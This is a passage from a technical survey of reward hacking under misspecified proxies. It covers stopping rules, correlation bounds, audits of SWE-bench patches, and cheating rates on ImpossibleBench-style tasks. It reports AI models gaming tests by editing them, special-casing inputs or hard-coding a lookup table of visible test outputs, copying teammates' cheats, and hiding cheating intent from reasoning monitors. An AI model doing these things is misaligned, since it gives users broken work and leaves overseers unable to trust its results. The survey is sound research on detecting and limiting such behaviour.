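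Their explanation leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ (theta), training should stop when the next step would raise the proxy by less than sin(θ) × ‖R‖ per unit of distance moved in occupancy space, where ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy after removing the part that no policy can affect. In the robot example, the angle is 60° and the size is √2, so the threshold is 1.22. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit in the first stage of training and by 0.71 in the second, so the rule stops training after the first stage, which is the best point. A designer who believed the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.48, train to the end and lose everything gained.

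In their experiments, with the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, so on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the robot's proxy had been exactly right, the same caution would have reduced the household's welfare by a sixth.

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier experiments on language models found that true reward first rises with the square root of the distance from the original model and then declines, and the same pattern appears when training uses no separate reward model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. Extreme values are then more common in the true goal than in the error, so very high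 proxy scores mostly reflect real quality. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an extremely large amount of information about the true reward.

### Correlation under a base policy

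Under the definition in Skalse and colleagues' earlier paper, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, and nearly every realistic proxy meets that condition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to how designers choose proxies. It assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies does this, even if other optimal policies do not.

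Suppose the base policy for the cleaning robot cleans each room half the time, for a welfare of 1.5. The proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward. Its worst optimal policy has a welfare of 2, so it isn't hackable in this sense, even though one room may go uncleaned. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.45, and its worst optimal policy has a welfare of 1, so it is hackable.

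One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The true goal is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. When trained to maximise the proxy, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

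Human drivers almost never block a ramp, and the theory builds on that fact. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy by the chi-squared divergence, χ², between occupancy measures. With μ(s, a) as the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a) − 1

Let G_true and G_proxy be the policy's gains over the base policy in average reward per step, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Their theorem is

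G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r

The bound applies only when everything the policy does is something the base policy sometimes does. If the right-hand side is above 0, the policy is certain to beat the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation, which yields a tighter bound:

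G_true ≥ r × G_proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_proxy²)

The three-answer example has a correlation of 0.88. The table converts both bounds into the lowest true value that they allow.

| Policy | χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Always the first answer | 1.04 | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.9 |
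| Always the third answer | 49 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

Both bounds certify the first answer as an improvement and warn about the third, although the third earns more proxy reward.

The weak point is estimating r. A designer who samples 20 answers has a 67 percent chance of not seeing the third answer. In that case the designer would conclude that the proxy is perfect, because the correlation between the two rewards is exactly 1 on the other two answers.

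The theorem suggests training on the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(1 − r²). Language-model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action instead. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their penalty. Small changes in action can add up, as in their simulation of diabetes treatment, where slightly smaller insulin doses eventually took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. KL also penalises rare behaviour too lightly. If a policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.013, while χ² is about 1,000. If that answer has a proxy score of a million, the change raises the average proxy score by about 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026)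 explains that when extreme proxy scores are common enough, the average can rise without limit however tightly KL is capped, and proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence can prevent this.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
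|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to hacking every time, and training with the occupancy penalty always improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, it still recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement, so a policy can avoid hacking in this sense and still incur most of the total loss. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. Choosing it required the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice.

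Liu and colleagues train directly against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r. They report better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty in five environments. However, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be in states the base policy never visits.

### A means treated as an end

An agent can produce the worst possible outcome even when its proxy correlates almost perfectly with the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses Van Roy's three-state problem, where a proxy that overrates the intermediate state can keep the agent there forever. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that makes full circuits of 102 steps earns a true reward of 9.79 a step.

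People value the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. Its value, meaning the extra reward to expect from being there instead of in the common state, is 979. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β (beta) if, up to scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β) × reward + β × value. Here are the numbers for β = 0.02:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
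|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

Under this proxy, making circuits earns (18.6 + 999.8)/102 = 9.98 per step, and staying in the intermediate state earns 18.6. The optimal policy stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any β above about 1.1 percent has the same effect.

The proxy's correlation with the true reward is nevertheless 0.9998 if the base policy makes circuits. Its largest error is 19.6, nearly twice the range of average true reward, which runs only from −1 to 9.79 because the agent can reach the goal so rarely. Comparing the error with the reward for the goal is misleading, because it makes the error look small, at under 2 percent. Skalse and colleagues raised this problem about judging regret against the size of a reward.

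The occupancy penalty works here. Reward depends only on the state, so policies can be compared by how often they visit each state. The base policy spends 1 step in 102 in the intermediate state, so a policy that stays there has a χ² divergence of 101 from the base policy. At the strength that Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem suggests, the penalty is 19.4, which lowers the score for staying from 18.6 to −0.8, well below the 9.98 for circuits.

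Standard reward learning can cause conflation. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares single steps and chooses based on where each one leads, while the learning method assumes that the choices reflect immediate reward. Given enough comparisons, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. They expect problems when a rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding state on the way to it is easy to stay in. Potential shaping can reward the same progress safely because the agent loses the bonus if it leaves or lingers.

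### What each measure needs and what it limits

| Measure | What the designer needs | Policies whose loss it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | A limit on the error for every state and action | Every policy within the slack |
| Average error | True rewards for a sample of the data | Policies that stay close to the data |
| EPIC | True rewards for sampled transitions that cover what optimal policies do | Every policy optimal for the proxy, but very loosely |
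| STARC | True rewards for sampled transitions, and a way to run the environment | Every policy within the slack, up to the constant U |
| Angle with early stopping | An upper limit on the angle, and occupancy measures during training | The policy at which training stops |
| Correlation | True rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour | Each policy according to its distance from the base policy |

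Only the largest error and STARC limit how bad the worst reward-equivalent policy can be at a chosen slack, and both require information about behaviour that no system has yet shown. In a small simulator, a designer can get this information by scoring every state and action. For a language model, nobody can check the proxy on every possible answer, so average error and correlation are usually the only measures available. They can support a claim about one trained model once someone has measured how far it has moved from the model that produced the data, but they don't limit how bad the other policies that would have earned the same reward could be.

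## Measuring the gap in trained models

A language model can give too many answers for anyone to calculate which is the worst. But a designer can collect answers that earned the same score and judge them by a fuller standard to see how much they differ. This gives an estimate of the best-worst gap, the difference in true welfare between the best and worst behaviours that an objective scores equally. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a common score is whether a program passes a set of tests. All the programs that pass get the same score, and people can then examine them more closely.

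### Sampling solutions with the same score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the score. Write down the task, the scoring rule, the slack and what the system has to work with, including its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts.
2. Collect many solutions that reach the score, using different models, prompts and random seeds. Keep a count of the attempts that fell short.
3. Judge each solution by a fuller measure of welfare, such as extra tests or an expert's review.
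4. For each task, report the number of solutions, the best, the mean, a low percentile and the worst found.
5. Search deliberately for worse solutions that still reach the score. Report these separately, because they show what the objective permits and not how often it happens.

Striking examples can't show how common a behaviour is, so counting matters. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts of surprising AI solutions, 16 of them newly recorded from the researchers involved. They selected the accounts for being surprising, so the collection shows that such solutions occur but not how often.

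The fuller measure has to be one the system could not optimise. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies and separates the checks a system could use while working from the evidence evaluators kept back until the end. A test the system saw is part of the proxy. New tests can also share the system's mistakes. If one model misreads a request and writes both the program and the tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same misreading.

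### Patches that pass the same tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. An automated grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that developers hired by OpenAI screened for quality.

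Four studies applied a fuller measure to patches that passed this grader. Two, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), ran more tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for inputs on which a patch and the developers' own fix behave differently. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) relied on the judgment of the projects' maintainers.

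| Study | Passing patches | Fuller measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three tools | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% fail |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | New tests that compare each patch with the developers' fix | 29.6% behave differently |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Strengthened tests | 19.8% fail |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 from Claude Opus 4.8 | Search for differences from the developers' fix | 31.5% behave differently |
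| METR | 265 from five models | Maintainers' review | About half would not be merged, after adjusting for noise |

The developers' own fix passes the same tests, so every wrong patch that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Yu and colleagues found at least one such wrong patch for 251 of the 500 tasks. If a correct patch is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is 1 in each of those tasks, although the average passing patch is worth about 0.8. Reporting only the average would hide that the tests accept a wrong patch in about half of the tasks.

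In one of these tasks, the patch had to send a password to another program as text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. With the stronger tests, the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

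Wang and colleagues first found that the grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. Running the rest exposed 68 faulty patches. They then had a language model write tests that either the tool's patch or the developers' patch would pass, but not both. In one case, a geometry library was wrongly rejecting ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but the tool's patch switched it off in the affected mode, so points that really had imaginary coordinates got through.

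But a patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51. They estimate that 11 percent of all passing patches are wrong, counting only the clear errors. If all the unsettled patches were wrong too, the figure would be at least 28 percent.

The same doubt applies to the result from Ma and colleagues. Opus 4.8 passed 425 of the 500 tasks, and the audit found that 134 of these patches (31.5 percent) differed from the developers' fixes, though some may be acceptable alternatives. Ma and colleagues report that 26.8 percent of passing patches were overturned, but that figure is 134 as a share of all 500 tasks.

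METR's review comes closest to measuring what maintainers want. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of those. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

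The maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the problem, so a rejected patch may be nearly good enough. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, and that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result measures how much the test score leaves out, and better prompting might close much of the gap.

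The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be averaged. Wu, Feng and colleagues refuse to pool such figures for this reason. A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct, and a maintainer can reject a patch that has no errors.

### Why sampling misses the worst case

Suppose a fraction p of the passing solutions have some serious fault. The chance that n random samples include none of them is

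(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1 percent of solutions, 100 samples miss it 37 percent of the time and 300 samples miss it 5 percent of the time. If it occurs in one solution in 10,000, 100 samples miss it 99 percent of the time. When n samples contain no case of a fault, its rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out rates above about 3 percent at that confidence level.

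More samples don't fully solve the problem, because they all come from current models, whereas the worst value W(ε) also covers solutions that no current model would write. A sample may also miss the best solution, so it tends to understate the gap by making the worst value look too high and the best value too low.

A deliberate search can find faults that sampling misses. Yu and colleagues asked a language model to write subtly wrong patches that still passed the existing tests. These patches showed the researchers which faults to look for, and they wrote new tests to catch them. They could then show that at least one agent's passing patch was wrong in 251 tasks, up from 198, although the agents' patches had not changed.

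Selecting more strongly on the score can also yield bad solutions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and added no new requirements. For each program, the researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

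One task required OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a C compiler. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept the version with the highest visible score, so it selected the lookup table. A designer who sampled only early attempts would not have found this strategy.

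Most failures were less blatant. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Each task has a reference program that passes every visible and hidden test, so on this task two programs with perfect visible scores can differ by 65 percentage points or more on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call any positive difference between the visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Users are harmed equally whether the agent cheated or failed to notice a problem, but the remedies differ.

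They tracked both the typical difference, measured as the average of the middle half of the programs, and the 90th percentile. Longer search did not bring the typical difference to zero, and the 90th percentile often rose. The 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

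### Sudden drops as capability grows

Earlier experiments on simulated agents had shown that a measurement on one model may not hold for a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted nine faulty proxies into three kinds and trained agents on them in four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks and, in some tests, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

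| Kind of fault | Example | Proxies tested | Proxies for which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right goals | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity in place of the goal | Average speed in place of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| The right quantity over too small an area | Speed measured only near a motorway entrance | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases where true reward fell, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, small networks merged their cars onto the motorway and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' later traffic tests. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political cost. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much illness. This kept both infections and average restrictions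 low but would have been unpopular.

In one traffic experiment, researchers varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's choice of acceleration. As control became finer and the agents more capable, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so people got worse results.

Greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward. Since it is hard to predict when such changes in behavior will occur or whether they will help or harm, a designer should repeat the sampling whenever the model or its training changes substantially.

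### Tests that only an unintended solution can pass

With ordinary tests, someone has to judge whether each passing solution is good. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making it impossible to pass honestly. It alters a programming task's tests so that they contradict the written description. A "one-off" version changes one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. A "conflicting" version keeps the correct answer and adds a test that requires a different one. The model is instructed to follow the description, so it can pass only by breaking its instructions.

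The rate of cheating is then the pass rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one-off tasks built from SWE-bench and 54 percent of conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. The models cheated in four ways: editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, counting calls so that the same input could give different answers, and writing special cases for the tested inputs.

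Small changes to the set-up could greatly change how often models cheated. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when instructed to pass all the tests, and 1 percent of the time when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change in instructions lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85 percent to 33 percent. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average rate across all models on the SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

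Cheating fell to nearly zero when the models could not see the tests, but a model that cannot see a faulty test has little chance of writing a special case for it. A low cheating rate can therefore reflect a lack of opportunity or skill rather than a preference for honest work.

These rates measure how often a model uses an unintended strategy when the intended one earns nothing. This is a reversal, because cheating earns strictly more than an honest attempt. In a tie, the honest solution also passes, so the model has no such incentive to cheat. The rates therefore can't substitute for the best-worst gap on ordinary tasks. A model might never cheat on an impossible task and still write careless patches that pass weak tests. The rates also don't measure how much harm a cheat would do, because they count an obvious special case and a concealed one equally.

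### Rates for models of 2026

Two studies from November 2026 used tasks of this kind to test recent models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models, each working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents alone and in teams that shared a record of one another's work. Vaid's instructions always forbade the cheat.

| Model | Situation | Rate of cheating |
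|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Alone | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Alone | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shown a teammate's accepted cheat | 0 of 84 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Alone | 7% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | In a team, first round | 133 of 408 (33%) |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Shown a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, the rise in cheating from 7 to 33 percent occurred before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. An evaluator who tested the model alone without the sentence would have reported a far lower rate than a team of agents might show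 in use.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another team, using a different set-up, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Ranking companies on either result would be premature.

The choice of tasks also affects the headline figure. Half of the tasks in Ghosh's study were one-off and half were conflicting. Every cheat was a special case in the code, but a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, and no model passed a conflicting task. All 39 of Sonnet's cheats therefore came from the 90 one-off tasks, a rate of 43 percent.

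Cheating also does not rise or fall steadily with capability. Sonnet 5.5 cheated more than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On Zhao and colleagues' tasks, models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had a smaller gap between visible and hidden pass rates. A stronger model can do better on hidden tests even if it is no more inclined to follow instructions, because making a program work in new situations takes skill.

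### Errors in the fuller measure

The tests, reviewers and instructions used for a fuller measure also have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated process with human supervision classified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of tasks are broken.

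These faults push the results in opposite directions. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so good solutions fail, while others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen to 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give only 70 percent, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks.

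Stronger tests can introduce new errors. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their added tests at first required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8 percent figure. When they excluded those tasks instead, the stronger tests rejected 15.2 percent of the patches. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 that did what the task required but failed a faulty hidden test, then passed once the researchers repaired the test.

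Impossible tasks can be faulty too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the edits in ImpossibleBench broke the test files of 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench. Some of the edited files could not run. Zhong and colleagues had checked their edits by confirming that both the correct patch and an empty patch failed, but both patches also fail when the test file can't run. A model can pass such a task only by repairing or replacing the file, so these tasks probably make cheating look rarer than it is. If a model cheated on half of the sound one-off tasks and none of the broken ones, its measured cheating rate would be 42 percent.

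One safeguard is to check the fuller measure against solutions whose quality is already known. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for test suites by running each suite on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same problem. A good suite passes all the correct patches, including those that differ from the developers' fix, and fails the incorrect ones.

Evaluators can check human and AI judges in the same way. Let s be the share of bad solutions that a judge flags and f the share of good solutions that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share r of a sample, the true share of bad solutions is about

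(r − f) / (s − f)

Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If such a monitor raised no false alarms and flagged 10 percent of a SWE-bench sample, the true rate of cheating would be between 15 and 24 percent. The METR maintainers made the opposite error, rejecting about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted.

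Unclear instructions cause errors that no judge can remove. When the request doesn't specify what a program should do, two reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a patch is wrong. Telling a model to pass all the tests creates a similar ambiguity when the task is impossible, because a model that cheats is following part of its instructions. Evaluators should publish the exact wording of their instructions, and preferably the results for more than one version.

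A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Ghosh found that only 1 of 570 transcripts mentioned that the task looked like a test or benchmark. This is weak evidence that the models did not notice, because the transcripts left out their private reasoning and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model states its intentions openly there. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and co-authors in which the training reward included the verdict of a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and co-authors in which a model learned to conceal its cheating even though the penalty applied only to its final actions. The concealed cheating carried over to tasks the model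 had not seen. An evaluator who counts only the cheating that a model admits in its reasoning can therefore mistake concealment for improvement.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a designer collects 100 programs that all pass the same tests, and a judge rates the true welfare each one produces on a scale from 0 to 10. These figures are invented.

| Welfare | Number of programs |
|---|---|
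| 10 | 70 |
| 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 |

The mean is (700 + 126 + 36 + 6)/100 = 8.68. The 10th percentile is 4, the worst program found is worth 2, and the gap within the sample is 10 − 2 = 8.

The designer then tests the judge on programs of known quality. The judge finds fault with 80 percent of the bad ones and mistakenly with 10 percent of the good ones. It found fault with 30 percent of the sample, so the true share of faulty programs is about (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 29 percent. The total barely changes because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of the 30 programs the judge marked down, about 7 are probably sound, and it probably missed about 6 faulty ones. A person should therefore check the three programs rated 2. If all three are sound, the gap in the sample falls to 6.

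Suppose the check confirms the ratings, and a later model trained harder on the same tests writes programs worth 2 in 30 percent of cases instead of 3 percent. The other kinds of program keep their relative shares. The mean falls to about 6.8, but the gap in the sample is still 8, because these programs could always pass the tests and the new model only writes them more often.

The designer now asks another model to write the most harmful program it can that still passes, and one of its attempts is worth 0. The gap is therefore 10, the whole width of the scale. The estimate of the first model's mean stays at 8.68, because this program was not part of the random sample. None of the original 100 programs was worth 0, so such programs probably make up less than 3 percent of what the first model writes. Even at 3 percent, they would lower its mean only to about 8.4.

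## Changing the objective to narrow the gap

The options below are ordered roughly by how much the designer must know, from most to least. A designer who has a full model of the task and a measure of true welfare can make the intended behaviour strictly best. Even a rough idea of how often an action helps people is enough for a designer to limit what the agent decides.

### Giving the intended behaviour a margin

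The obvious repair for the proxy [1, 1, 0] is to reward the kitchen too, but that reward has to be larger than the amount by which training usually falls short of the best return. With a slack of 0.01, a reward of 0.01 is too small, because the robot can skip the kitchen and still be within the slack. With a reward of 1, skipping the kitchen leaves the robot a full point short of the best return.

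Wu and colleagues show how to find such margins when the designer can add reward to certain squares of a grid, up to a fixed budget, and gains when the agent visits one of them. In their example with goals worth 3 and 2, a budget of 1 can only produce a tie, but a budget of 1.2 can make the route the designer wants better by 0.2.

An allocation is one way of placing the extra reward. Each behaviour is a best response under some set of allocations. At the edge of that set, a tiny change in the rewards can make another behaviour better. Wu and colleagues therefore look for an interior-point allocation, which lies away from the edge. Its margin is the total amount the added rewards can change before the behaviour stops being a best response.

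This works even in the other grid, where every route has a twin and no allocation produces a unique best response. Suppose the wanted behaviour tied with one that visited the rewarded squares less often. Slightly reducing the reward on each of those squares would make the wanted behaviour worse than the other, so the allocation would be on the edge. At an interior point, every tied behaviour must therefore give the designer the same payoff.

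An interior-point allocation can achieve the optimistic payoff exactly when the designer can reach that payoff without spending the whole budget. Wu and colleagues also prove that if some allocation guarantees the optimistic payoff however the agent breaks ties, then an interior-point allocation does too. Adding reward within the budget does not reduce their designer's payoff. In the earlier example, however, creating a margin by paying k for the kitchen lowered the household's welfare by k, and no payment was best.

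The argument also assumes that the designer values the same squares that carry the added reward. In another of their examples, the designer wants the agent to pass through one square but can only reward a later square, which two routes reach equally well. Any positive reward there is an interior point, yet the designer gets 1 on the route through the desired square and 0 on the other. A stricter condition avoids this by requiring the behaviour to stay optimal under small changes to the reward of any state and action. The best response is then unique, but nobody has a general test for when such a reward exists.

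To find the allocation with the largest margin, Wu and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. These unknowns record which actions the policy uses, since a best response uses only actions that are as good as any other. The calculation takes two steps:

1. Find the highest payoff the designer can get if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour.
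2. Hold the payoff at that level and maximise the margin c, requiring the policy to stay optimal when the reward on any one square rises or falls by c.

Testing one square at a time is enough, so three squares need only six tests.

They tried this on three security problems in which a defender places decoys to divert an attacker. The table compares an ordinary optimal allocation with the one with the largest margin. In both cases, the attacker picks the worst response for the defender within a slack of one millionth.

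| Problem | Optimistic payoff | Worst payoff, ordinary allocation | Worst payoff, largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| Attack on a computer network | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

In the network, the ordinary allocation put 1.218 units of reward on one decoy and nothing on the other. The robust allocation spread the full budget of 4 units across both decoys. On the smaller grid, a slack of 0.001 lowered the ordinary allocation's worst payoff to 0.107, compared with 0.379 for the robust allocation.

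A margin protects against small errors only. For an agent that errs at rate τ in the quantal response model, Wu and colleagues guarantee the designer at least this fraction of the optimal payoff:

1 − 2τ × log(number of actions) / (b(1 − γ))

Here b is the difference in the agent's return between its best deterministic policies and the next best ones. With four actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.001 and b = 0.5, the designer keeps at least 94 percent. With b = 0.01, the formula gives no guarantee. On the 10 × 10 grid with τ = 0.1, the robust allocation earned 0.001, while a designer who knew τ could have earned 0.194.

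The method also needs an exact model of the task. The search took 10 to 20 rounds on a laptop, and a single round on the 6 × 6 grid could take almost six minutes, so the method suits small planning problems but not language models.

### Designing for the worst response

A designer who cannot rule out every unintended strategy can choose the objective whose worst acceptable response is least bad. Economists study this problem in contracts between a principal and an agent.

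Bacchiocchi and colleagues make any contract tolerate a slack of δ by moving each payment a fraction √δ of the way towards the full value of the result. The agent then acts as if it maximised its old payoff plus √δ times the principal's old payoff. With all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, this limits the loss in three steps:

1. Any response within the slack earns the agent at most δ less, under the new contract, than the old best response does.
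2. The agent's old payoff was already highest at the old best response. So √δ times the fall in the principal's old payoff is at most δ, and the fall itself is at most √δ.
3. The principal also gives up a fraction √δ of what remains. Together, the two losses give the earlier bound of 2√δ − δ.

The same idea works for a training reward, and it sacrifices less welfare because the reward doesn't come out of anyone's welfare. If the designer adds s times true welfare to the proxy, every policy that scores within ε of the best on the new proxy has a true welfare of at least B(0) − ε/s, where B(0) is the highest true welfare among the policies that tied for best on the original proxy. For the cleaning robot with s = 0.1, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes [1.1, 1.1, 0.1]. With ε = 0.01, the robot can skip the kitchen at most a tenth of the time, so true welfare is at least 2.9.

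Random spot checks can add a share of true welfare to the objective. If an inspector scores one run in ten by the full standard and adds the score to the reward, the expected return is the proxy return plus a tenth of true welfare. The checks make the reward noisier, which can slow training, and they only help if the inspector notices what the proxy leaves out.

A large slack δ is expensive for the principal in any contract. The agent can always do nothing, so useful work must pay it at least δ more than idleness does. If the work creates a surplus of 0.3 and δ is 0.2, the principal can keep at most 0.1. The best cautious contract is easy to compute, although the equivalent problem in general leader-follower games is NP-hard. Bacchiocchi and colleagues solve one linear program for each of n + 1 cases and each pair of the agent's n actions, or 1,100 programs for ten actions.

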